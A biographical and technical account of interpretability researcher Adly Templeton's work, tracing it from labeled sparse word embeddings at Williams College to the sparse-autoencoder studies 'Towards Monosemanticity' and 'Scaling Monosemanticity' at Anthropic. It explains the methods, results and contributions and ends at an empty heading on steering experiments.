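# Adly Templeton: from sparse word embeddings to interpretability research at Anthropic

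## Williams College and interpretable word embeddings, 2018–2021

Adly Templeton is a machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained model represent. They are the first-listed author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic about finding understandable concepts inside a large language model. Templeton began publishing as an undergraduate at Williams College in Massachusetts, on the smaller problem of how to interpret word embeddings.

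### Word embeddings and neural networks

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. Programs compute these vectors from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The direction from one vector to another can also represent a relationship between words. In the best-known example, the difference between "man" and "woman" roughly matches the difference between "king" and "queen", so king − man + woman is close to queen.

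Neural networks produce many embeddings. A neural network passes a vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, often max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero. Each position in a layer's output is a neuron, and its value for a particular input is its activation. During training, a program measures the error in the network's outputs and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. Word2vec, the method that made embeddings practical in 2013, trains a small network to predict the words surrounding a given word. The activations of the network's middle layer become that word's embedding.

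This training procedure does not give any single dimension a meaning. It depends only on the vectors' positions relative to one another, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every distance and angle unchanged. Their final orientation is therefore arbitrary, as Templeton (2020) explains in *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding*. A concept such as gender probably lies along a direction that mixes many dimensions, so one entry of a word's vector reveals almost nothing about the word.

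### Sentence vectors and summaries

Templeton's first publication looked for meaning in single dimensions of sentence vectors. It grew out of ten weeks in the summer of 2017 at the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs, under the US National Science Foundation's Research Experience for Undergraduates program. An early version appears in the program's proceedings, *Machine Learning in Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing* (2017), edited by the computer science professor Jugal Kalita. The final version, *Exploring Sentence Vector Spaces through Automatic Summarization* (Templeton and Kalita, 2018), compared four ways of turning a sentence into a vector. Templeton and Kalita scored individual sentences by their word overlap with human-written summaries, subtracted the vector of the surrounding document from each sentence vector, and ran a regression to see which dimensions predicted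 the score. For paragraph vectors, a neural method, 29 of the 300 dimensions passed a significance threshold tightened to account for the number of dimensions tested. Skip-thought vectors, another neural method, had 5 out of 4,800. A weighted average of word vectors had 3, and the same average with a common component removed had none. The regressions predicted too weakly to build good summaries, and what property of a sentence each of the 29 dimensions tracked remained an open question.

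### A dictionary made of words

In their honors thesis of May 2020, advised by Duane Bailey with Andrea Danyluk as second reader, Templeton instead built new dimensions that have names from the start. A condensed, single-author version, *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2021), appeared at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing and interpreting neural networks for language.

The technique is sparse coding, which means writing a vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors picked from a large set. That set is the dictionary. (Templeton calls it a basis, while noting that it is not one in the mathematical sense, because it has far more vectors than the space has dimensions.) Take an ordinary "dense" embedding v_D, with 300 nonzero entries, and a matrix B that holds the dictionary vectors. The sparse code v_S is the list of weights that minimizes

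‖v_D − v_S B‖₂² + α‖v_S‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, the gap between the original vector and the one rebuilt from the code. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, a constant α times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It is a workable substitute for the more direct penalty on the number of nonzero weights, which is hard to optimize because a count changes in jumps. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a dictionary vector gets a weight of zero if using it would reduce the error by less than it would add to the penalty.

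Raising the constant α makes the codes shorter but less accurate. At α = 0.1, Templeton reports an average of 127 nonzero entries per code and a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 between the rebuilt vectors and the originals. At α = 0.35, the average falls to 20 entries, few enough to read at a glance, and the similarity falls to 0.67.

Others had already applied sparse coding to word embeddings, notably Manaal Faruqui and colleagues in 2015. They used dictionary learning, in which the program learns the dictionary from the data. A learned dictionary fits the data well, but its entries have no labels, so somebody has to inspect each one and guess what it stands for. The same work is needed with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild vectors from a few active parts, which another group had tried on word embeddings in 2018.

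Templeton drew the dictionary from the word embeddings, so if an entry is the vector for "nitrogen", the corresponding dimension of every sparse code already has the label "nitrogen". Although this meant the dictionary could not be freely optimized, Templeton found that reconstruction error was only slightly higher than for the vectors of Faruqui and colleagues at comparable sparsity. Templeton acknowledges in the thesis that for some dimensions the word only suggests the meaning and does not define it.

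**Grammar.** Early trials had produced codes such as

swimming = 0.45 swimmer + 0.41 swimmers + 0.28 pool + 0.13 diving + 0.03 rowing

in which every term carries some meaning and some grammar, mixed together. To separate them, Templeton added 11 grammatical vectors to the dictionary. One of them, C0, is the direction along which the 30,000 most frequent words vary most. Earlier researchers had linked it to words like "the" that turn up in every context. Another is the average of all capitalized words. Six are averages over a part of speech: nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers. The other three stand for changes of form, from singular to plural, from present tense to participle, and from present to past. For each change of form Templeton collected about 50 word pairs by hand and averaged the differences.

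Templeton then used the Gram–Schmidt procedure to make the 11 vectors perpendicular to one another, and subtracted from every dictionary word's vector the part that lay along them. No word vector lost more than half its length. To encode a new word, the program measures how far the word's vector extends along each grammatical vector, stores those 11 numbers, subtracts that part, and solves the sparse coding problem for the remainder. The L1 penalty doesn't apply to the grammatical numbers. A typical code at α = 0.35 has about 20 entries, of which 11 are grammatical and about nine are words.

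To choose the dictionary's words, Templeton started with the 30,000 most frequent words and kept only uncapitalized nouns, verbs and adjectives found in a standard English vocabulary. This left about 11,000 candidates. A selection procedure then added words until the dictionary had 3,000 entries, of which 2,989 were words and the rest were grammatical vectors. At each step it added the candidate with the highest average similarity to the whole vocabulary, but a vocabulary word counted for less in that average if the dictionary already contained something close to it. (The printed formula takes a maximum where this description calls for a minimum.) The first words chosen were "beautiful", "young", "murdering", "government" and "gorgeous".

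The rule mattered little for performance. When Templeton filled the dictionary with randomly chosen candidates, the scores for reconstruction, analogies and sentiment classification hardly changed. This agrees with a 2011 finding by Adam Coates and Andrew Ng that sparse coding works well even with vectors sampled at random from the data. Templeton expected the rule to make the codes easier to read, but checked this only informally, by comparing the codes for "swimming" under this rule and under one that picks the words farthest from one another.

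### Reading the equations

Both texts print a set of randomly selected words with their codes at α = 0.35. Leaving out the grammatical terms, the one for "carbon" runs:

carbon = 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + 0.09 aluminum + 0.07 greenhouse + 0.05 forestry + 0.02 sink

The equation describes the words that "carbon" appears with, not what carbon is made of, because an embedding can learn only such associations from text. "Nitrogen", "atoms" and "aluminum" come from chemistry, "fossil" and "greenhouse" from climate news, and Templeton traces "global" and "sink" to the phrases "global warming" and "carbon sink". Although "carbon" is a noun, its noun weight is −0.21 and its adjective weight is 0.16, possibly because it acts like an adjective in "carbon dioxide". Both weights are small, and Templeton prefers the interpretation that the code does not determine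 the word's part of speech.

Other equations are harder to interpret. "Churchill" is represented as 0.84 wartime, 0.40 quotation, 0.36 statesman and −0.14 astronomer. According to Templeton, the vectors for "statesman" and "astronomer" have much in common, and the negative weight cancels the shared part that does not apply to Churchill.

The "Coulson" example shows that a label can help even when the person reading it makes a mistake. Templeton took the name for a character in the Marvel films and found the code noisy. But its largest term is "hacking", at 0.85, with smaller weights on "solicitors" and "inquiry", and the source vectors came partly from news text. That fits Andy Coulson, the British newspaper editor convicted in 2014 over phone hacking, much better than the film character. The code still has many odd terms, such as "oats" and "tango", but the main one was probably right.

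### Tests of usefulness

To test whether the readable codes kept the information that makes embeddings useful, Templeton compared them with the dense vectors they came from (a public set called FastText), with the learned sparse codes of Faruqui and colleagues, and with dense vectors rebuilt from Templeton's codes. Two of the tests were classification tasks: IMDB, which asks whether a movie review is positive or negative, and TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number. For both, Templeton added up the vectors of all the words in a text and trained a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per dimension, on the sum. The third test used analogies of the king-and-queen type, in which the program must find the exact word.

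| Vectors | Nonzero entries | IMDB accuracy (%) | TREC accuracy (%) | Analogies solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (FastText) | 300 | 85.35 | 84.2 | 0.88 |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 136 | 85.54 | 84.4 | 0.65 |
| Templeton, α = 0.1 | 127 | 87.51 | 86.2 | 0.50 |
| Templeton, α = 0.35 | 20 | 86.46 | 84.0 | 0.20 |
| Rebuilt from codes, α = 0.1 | 300 | 85.08 | 81.4 | 0.83 |
| Rebuilt from codes, α = 0.35 | 300 | 83.00 | 75.8 | 0.33 |

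Templeton had expected interpretability to reduce accuracy, but the codes at α = 0.1 did better than the dense vectors in classification. The margin on TREC is small, since the test set has about 500 questions and two percentage points equal ten questions. The IMDB margin of 2.16 points is based on far more cases. Part of the gain may come from the number of dimensions, since a regression on the sparse codes has 3,000 weights and one on dense vectors has 300. That would explain why the rebuilt vectors, which contain no information beyond what is in the codes, score lower than the codes. But the number of dimensions cannot explain the whole gain, because the codes of Faruqui and colleagues also had 3,000 dimensions and barely improved on the dense vectors.

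The regression weights are also readable, which was the purpose. At α = 0.1, the largest weights by magnitude for predicting a positive review were −157 on "dreadful", −153 on "horrible", +150 on "fabulous" and −140 on "dull". These weights apply to dimensions rather than words, so any word whose code contains some "dreadful" makes a positive prediction less likely. The first weight that made no obvious sense was the 24th, +74 on "shall". Templeton looked up the words that score highest on that dimension and found "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". The regression had apparently associated a formal, slightly archaic tone with positive reviews.

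The results on TREC were more mixed. "Poet" and "songwriter" were sensible indicators of questions about people, as was "cabinets" in its political sense. But Templeton found no good reason for the high weights on "successive", "most" or "particular", and suspected that some of them reflected overfitting to a small dataset.

The method failed badly on analogies. At α = 0.1, accuracy was 0.83 with the rebuilt vectors but 0.50 with the sparse codes. The codes had therefore kept most of the relevant information, and the drop came from working with them directly. Two words with nearly the same meaning may be encoded with different dictionary entries, which makes the angle between their codes large. At α = 0.35, most of the loss occurred before that step, since accuracy was only 0.33 even with the rebuilt vectors.

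### Tests of readability

Templeton measured interpretability with a word intrusion task. A human rater sees five words: the four that score highest on a dimension and an intruder drawn at random from the bottom half of the ranking. If the dimension means something to people, the rater should be able to spot the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Templeton hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, three for each question, and collected just over 800 answers for each kind of vector.

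Raters found the intruder 31% of the time with the dense vectors, which confirms how little their single dimensions convey. They found it 77% of the time with the codes of Faruqui and colleagues, 80% with Templeton's codes, and 84% with Templeton's codes when they saw the label as a hint. According to the thesis, the codes in this test were those with α = 0.1.

Most of the improvement, then, comes from sparsity, which the learned dictionary already provided. The step from 0.77 to 0.80 is within the margin of error. The labels add four points (p = .040), and the method clearly beats the earlier one only when they are shown (p = .00055). These p-values somewhat overstate the significance, since the confidence intervals match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, although three raters answered each question. Showing a hint arguably makes the comparison unequal, but a learned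 dictionary has none to show, and Templeton set out to supply one without human effort. A larger reservation is that raters never judged the short codes at α = 0.35 that the texts print as equations, so the evidence for readability comes from codes six times as long.

### Admitted weaknesses

Templeton lists reconstruction error as a serious drawback, since it adds noise to anything built on the codes. Another is instability, because sparse coding can assign very different codes to similar vectors. The thesis gives the example of "swim" and "swimming", which should differ only in the participle dimension. They do differ there (−0.55 against 0.17), but "volleyball" appears only in the code for "swimming", and "dolphins" drops from 0.34 to 0.19.

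The separation of grammar from meaning was also incomplete. The code for "swim" includes "walk", while the code for "swimming" includes "walking", even though Templeton had subtracted the grammatical vectors from every dictionary word. The pattern held across the vocabulary, with verbs making up 17 percent of the dictionary words used to encode verbs and 7 percent of those used to encode other words. Numbers had the worst codes, perhaps because the filters had kept all numbers out of the dictionary. The codes for years included words like "noted" and "consequence", which reliably distinguish years from other numbers but are no help in interpreting them.

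Templeton was equally doubtful about word intrusion as a measure of interpretability. It tests dimensions one at a time, whereas interpretability is most useful in a finished classifier, where Templeton had no way to measure it. They wrote that a more basic problem was the field's lack of any framework for what it means for a word embedding to be interpretable.

One question Templeton raised for future work was how these methods apply to deep learning models, which are networks with many layers. The labeled dictionary does not carry over directly. Each word embedding is named by its word, but the activations inside a deep network change with every input and have no such names, so a dictionary drawn from them would again need someone to work out what its entries mean.

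## Joining Anthropic and "Towards Monosemanticity", 2021–2023

Templeton's earliest known byline at Anthropic dates from May 2023. When and how Templeton joined the company, and any jobs held between Williams and Anthropic, are not public. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes, Templeton is the third-listed author of two notes on dictionary learning. The team had decided to apply dictionary learning to the activations of trained networks, which was close to the question Templeton had left open in 2021, and was building the software for a large study.

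### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Taking a network apart neuron by neuron is the simplest approach, but it rarely works because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image-recognition network, one neuron fires on both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Knowing that such a neuron is active reveals little about what the network is processing.

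One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. Each combination is a direction in the space of activations, called a feature. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular features interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm if only a few are active at once. That is plausible for text, since any one passage touches on very few of all possible topics. If the hypothesis is right, a neuron looks polysemantic because many features share it.

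The team first tried to design networks that could not use superposition. They trained networks with very few neurons active at a time, in some cases only one, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Brian Chen, who ran these experiments, then built a small example that shows why.

A hypothetical model has a single neuron that is either on or off. It sees four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each has a different correct next word. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct word. It is zero if the model is certain and right.

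- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's word with certainty. For the other three inputs it can only spread its guess evenly over three words, at a loss of ln 3 each time. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8.
- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words. The loss is ln 2 every time, or about 0.7.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though a model with one neuron and one direction has no superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training a network to predict text will generally favor polysemantic neurons even when superposition is impossible. They therefore stopped trying to build a cleaner network and worked on decomposing the activations of an ordinary one. The example depends on the loss, since the two arrangements can be equally good under squared error, which they used to learn the dictionary.

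### How the sparse autoencoder works

"Towards Monosemanticity" aims to turn a vector of 512 activations into a much longer list of feature weights, most of them zero. Infinitely many lists would give the same vector, so the problem has a useful answer only if the list is required to be sparse.

Established methods of dictionary learning search for each list in many steps. The team tried several but settled on the sparse autoencoder, even though two members had warned in the May notes that it was fragile and sensitive to its settings. They chose it partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that the stronger methods might find structure in the activations that the network itself could not use, whereas an autoencoder has about the same computing power as one of the network's own layers.

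For a vector of activations x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimizes the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖f‖₁

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector b_d, multiplies the result by a table of weights W_e, adds another constant vector b_e, and applies ReLU, the function max(0, x). The result, f, holds one activation for each feature. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, sums the results, and adds b_d back. The directions are the columns of a second table, W_d, which is the dictionary. Training adjusts both tables and both constant vectors together.

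The loss has the same two parts as in Templeton's 2021 work, a squared reconstruction error and an L1 penalty, with λ in place of α. Bricken and colleagues also fix the length of every dictionary vector at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the activations smaller, without making the activations any sparser.

A practical problem is that some of the autoencoder's units stop firing. A unit that always outputs zero receives no useful correction from training, so it tends to stay dead. Templeton and Trenton Bricken, the paper's first-listed author, introduced a procedure called resampling to bring such units back:

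1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, the program lists the units that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. It measures the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead unit it draws one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss, so that badly reconstructed inputs are the likeliest choices.
4. It points the unit's dictionary vector in the direction of that input. The unit's encoder weights get the same direction, but only a fifth of the average length among live units.

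The short encoder weights make the new unit fire weakly at first, so it disturbs the others as little as possible. Resampling increased the number of features likely to be interpretable. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down if the program resampled too often.

### The one-layer experiment

The team tested the method on a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, an ordinary small neural network that processes each position separately. This transformer had one layer, with 512 neurons in its MLP, and the team trained it on 100 billion tokens from a public collection called the Pile. Because the transformer has only one layer, each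 feature acts almost directly on the output, so it is easy to calculate which tokens a feature makes more likely.

The team trained the autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the MLP's activations. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Of these, 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and looked like artifacts of training. The team excluded both groups from its analyses.

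The fullest case study concerns a feature that fires on text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", but a second Arabic feature did.

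The autoencoder is trained without information about how the rest of the network uses the activations, so the feature's effect on the output is a separate check. When the team set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also tried steering, or changing a model's behavior by setting a feature's activation to a chosen value. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the continuation matched their interpretation of the feature.

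No single neuron does the same job. The team checked the 20 inputs that most strongly activate each neuron and found Arabic for only one neuron, in just one of its 20 inputs. A second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.91, so the feature is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

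Bricken and colleagues say they chose their case studies because they were easy to analyze. To judge typical features, co-author Adam Jermyn scored a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8 out of 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

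Jermyn looked at examples from the whole range of each feature's activation, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning if a rater sees only its strongest examples. Templeton's 2021 word intrusion test had that weakness because it showed raters only the four highest-scoring words. But it was better in using three outside raters for each question, whereas in 2023 Jermyn alone scored all 412 ranges of activation, from 162 features and neurons. Using one rater can't easily explain a gap as large as that between 12 and 0, but the exact scores reflect one person's judgment.

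The team also had Anthropic's language model Claude write a description of each feature and then use it to predict where the feature would fire. Claude's predictions were better for features than for neurons. Claude also guessed which tokens each feature or neuron makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

As a control, Templeton made copies of the transformer with randomly shuffled weights. These copies had learned nothing useful, yet their features had a higher median score for predicted activations than the real network's. Many of the copies' features fired on just one token, which is easy to describe. The real network's features did better in the human ratings and in the test of effects on the output. A good automated score for a feature's activations is therefore weak evidence that the feature reflects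 something the network has learned.

To test how completely the features captured the MLP's work, the team also replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's performance, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. The team considers such percentages overestimates because the baseline is a model with no working MLP, which is very easy to beat.

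Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model and found that the main results held. But more than half of Nanda's features fired very rarely, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights. Nanda could not work out what their shared direction represented.

### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries divide broad features into narrower ones, a pattern Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

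Of the three base64 features, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token for six consecutive spaces. When they decoded the strings that activated it, they found ordinary text. The tiny model was distinguishing base64-encoded text from other base64 data, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

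Features for common words split too. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that fired mainly on "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working in parallel, had described something similar a month earlier in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They found several features for apostrophes, including one for words like "I'll" and one for words like "don't".

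"Towards Monosemanticity" suggests that related features point in similar directions, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster of them with one general feature. The size of the dictionary would then work like the resolution of an image. But the L1 penalty may cause some of the splitting. A single feature for "the in physics" makes a sparser code than one feature for "the" plus another for physics, so the autoencoder might combine two things that the network represents separately. The authors think the network does have combined features to some extent, because such features allow sharper predictions about the next word.

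In the May notes, Templeton and colleagues had hoped to find the correct number of features by measuring how much information it takes to store a dictionary together with its codes. If features keep splitting, there may be no correct number. On artificial data with a known number of features, the best trade-off between information and reconstruction error came at the right number. On the transformer's activations, however, the measure did not generally agree with the team's impression of which dictionaries were interpretable.

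### Templeton's contribution

The byline marks five people as core contributors and lists Templeton second, after Bricken. According to the paper's contributions statement, Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders and argued for their use. Bricken and Templeton then did the research needed to make them work, including testing settings, improving the algorithm, introducing resampling, and showing how much the amount of data mattered. Their coauthors add that it is hard to communicate "just how much work" the two put into this.

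Much of Templeton's other work was engineering. They built and maintained the project's basic software with Bricken, Tom Henighan and Tristan Hume, and scaled up the experiments to large numbers of tokens with Bricken and Tom Conerly. Templeton also wrote the tools for switching off features on a large scale, helped collect the data for the visualizations, and helped study individual features closely. Templeton and Bricken drafted the detailed appendix on dictionary learning. Chris Olah, Joshua Batson and Jermyn drafted most of the main text, and Henighan led the project.

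When Anthropic announced the paper on October 5, 2023, it described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as "engineering rather than science". "Towards Monosemanticity" estimates that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters.

### Comparison with the 2021 method

Both methods produce sparse codes. Templeton's 2021 method used a chosen dictionary whose entries were already labeled, whereas the autoencoder learns its dictionary, so a person or a language model has to work out afterwards what each feature means. The 2021 method also solved a separate optimization problem for every word and allowed negative weights. The autoencoder computes each code in one pass, and its ReLU rules out negative activations.

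A word embedding gives each word one vector for all its uses, which is why the code for "carbon" mixed chemistry with climate news. A transformer's activations, by contrast, depend on the surrounding text, so the same word can activate different features in different places. Because the network uses these activations to produce its output, researchers can test what a feature means by changing it and observing the output, which they cannot do with an embedding alone.

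In their discussion of earlier research, Bricken and colleagues name five studies of word embeddings but not *Word Equations*, in which Templeton had discussed four of the five, including one that used a sparse autoencoder. No known statement by Templeton or Anthropic connects the two projects, and their similar mathematics does not show that one led to the other. Sparse coding was a standard technique, and the Anthropic team had proposed dictionary learning as a response to superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), before Bricken argued for autoencoders.

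## First author of "Scaling Monosemanticity", 2024

"Towards Monosemanticity" left open whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model. Such a model might need dictionaries too expensive to train, or it might represent concepts in a way the method could not capture. In "Scaling Monosemanticity," Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model in the family Anthropic then offered to the public. Their paper came out on May 21, 2024, eleven weeks after the model. The team extracted millions of features, found many that people could interpret, and changed the model's behavior by changing single features.

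### Templeton's role

Templeton is the first of the paper's 26 authors. The original web version marks Templeton and Tom Conerly as core contributors, and a later PDF version gives them equal credit. First authorship here reflects Templeton's large share of the work. Tom Henighan led the project and is the corresponding author.

Most of the work listed under Templeton's name in the contributions statement is engineering. Templeton wrote the code that splits one autoencoder across several processors, a technique called tensor parallelism, which was needed because the dictionaries were so large. Anthropic did not publish the length of the vectors inside Claude 3 Sonnet, but the largest autoencoder would need about 67 billion weights for every thousand dimensions. With Conerly, Templeton also enlarged the system that collects activations from the model, sped up the loading of training data,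 and took primary responsibility for handling failed software tests. They helped design the program that managed the project's many interdependent computing jobs, helped extend the feature visualizations to millions of features, and organized a cleanup of the whole team's code.

Templeton's scientific contributions were mainly to the training method. Conerly, Templeton, Trenton Bricken and Jonathan Marcus ran most of the experiments that improved the algorithm. Templeton also supported Nick Turner's tests of how well features match their descriptions. The statement does not name Templeton among the people who found the safety-related features, drafted the text or ran the steering experiments, which Jack Lindsey led.

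### Engineering at a larger scale

In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic compares the increase in scale to going from a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn V. The engineering was difficult because models of this size require heavy parallel computation. The work also carried a scientific risk, because large models behave differently from small ones. The company says its experience training Claude carried over to training the autoencoders.

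Anthropic's researchers described some of the practical problems in a video discussion, which Strad, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, has summarized. The autoencoders for small models had fit on a single GPU, but for a commercial model the team had to decide how to distribute the weights over several. The team also had to shuffle the training data so that the autoencoder would not learn patterns from its order, and this step delayed the experiments more and more as the data grew to petabytes (millions of gigabytes). The team then designed a new shuffling method, which the contributions statement credits to Marcus with help from Conerly.

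The researchers also talked about predicting which code will serve a single experiment and which will last long enough to be worth optimizing. Strad does not name the speakers, so these remarks are evidence of the team's views, not of Templeton's own.

### Changes to the method

The 2023 autoencoders took their input from an MLP. The new ones take it from the residual stream at the midpoint of the model. The residual stream is the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. It is shorter than the list of MLP activations, so training takes less compute.

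Training on the residual stream also reduces a problem that the team calls cross-layer superposition. A network may compute one feature partly in one layer and partly in another, so an autoencoder trained on a single MLP would capture only part of it. The residual stream combines these parts because it sums the outputs of all earlier layers, though it still lacks whatever later layers contribute. The team chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. The evidence they cite includes a January 2024 note that Templeton co-wrote about an eight-layer model.

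The penalty changed too. Training now minimizes the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖₂

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its dictionary vector. The factor ‖dᵢ‖₂ does the job of the 2023 rule that fixed every dictionary vector's length at 1, but it leaves the lengths free. If a vector doubles in length and its activation halves, the reconstruction and the penalty both stay the same. Bricken proposed the change, and Conerly and Templeton confirmed that it was an improvement.

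The team used scaling laws, which are regular trends in how the loss falls as training gets larger, to decide how to allocate computation. The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so the same amount can train a large dictionary briefly or a smaller one for longer. The team tried many combinations at practical sizes and found that the lowest achievable loss followed an approximate power law, meaning that each doubling of computation reduced it by about the same percentage. As computation increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to set the length of the largest training run.

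### The three dictionaries

The team trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features | Dead | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is eight times the size of the middle one but has only about 4.3 times as many live features, so much of the extra computing power went to units that contribute almost nothing. Some of the dead features may just be rare, since a feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has roughly a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million.

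In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The features therefore leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and that part may matter to the model's computation.

### Testing what features mean

The best-known feature, from the largest dictionary, fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and each time this feature had the highest average activation. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

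To test such interpretations, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, compare each feature's description with about 1,000 texts on which the feature fired. Opus scored each text from 0, if the description was irrelevant to it, to 3, if the description cleanly identified the text that activated the feature. The team tested four features this way: the bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Strong activations consistently scored high. Weak ones were less specific. The bridge feature, for example, fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and other bridges.

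This matters because weak activations are the most common. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online response, objects that most of the bridge feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. The critic roughly estimates from the team's graph that the name fits less than 10% of them. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behavior. That is a reasonable defense of the name, but anyone using a feature as an alarm would have to set a threshold rather than treat every activation as a detection.

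The team found it harder to measure how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present. They found no unbiased way to generate text about a concept at scale, so the Wikipedia sentences are only a basic check.

The four features were also chosen for being easy to interpret. For a fairer comparison, the team had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then tested how well the descriptions predicted new activations. The descriptions of features did significantly better. Most of the sampled features also weren't just copies of neurons. For 82% of those from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Still, Templeton's 2023 control with shuffled weights had shown that automated scores can mislead, so tests of what the features do are stronger evidence.

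One of these tests used the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The model has to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California, then to Sacramento. The team set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, so someone looking only at the strongest activations would have missed it.

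When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if they represent steps in the reasoning. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts.

### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To find out which concepts have a feature, they studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase, took the five most active features, and had Claude describe them. A human rater then decided whether any description referred specifically to the concept.

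Whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept depended largely on how often the concept's name appears in text. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. If 35% of features were live, as in the largest dictionary, this would mean training nearly three billion features.

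Information can be present even without a dedicated feature for it. The team points out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Templeton's earlier word equations worked similarly.

### Steering experiments

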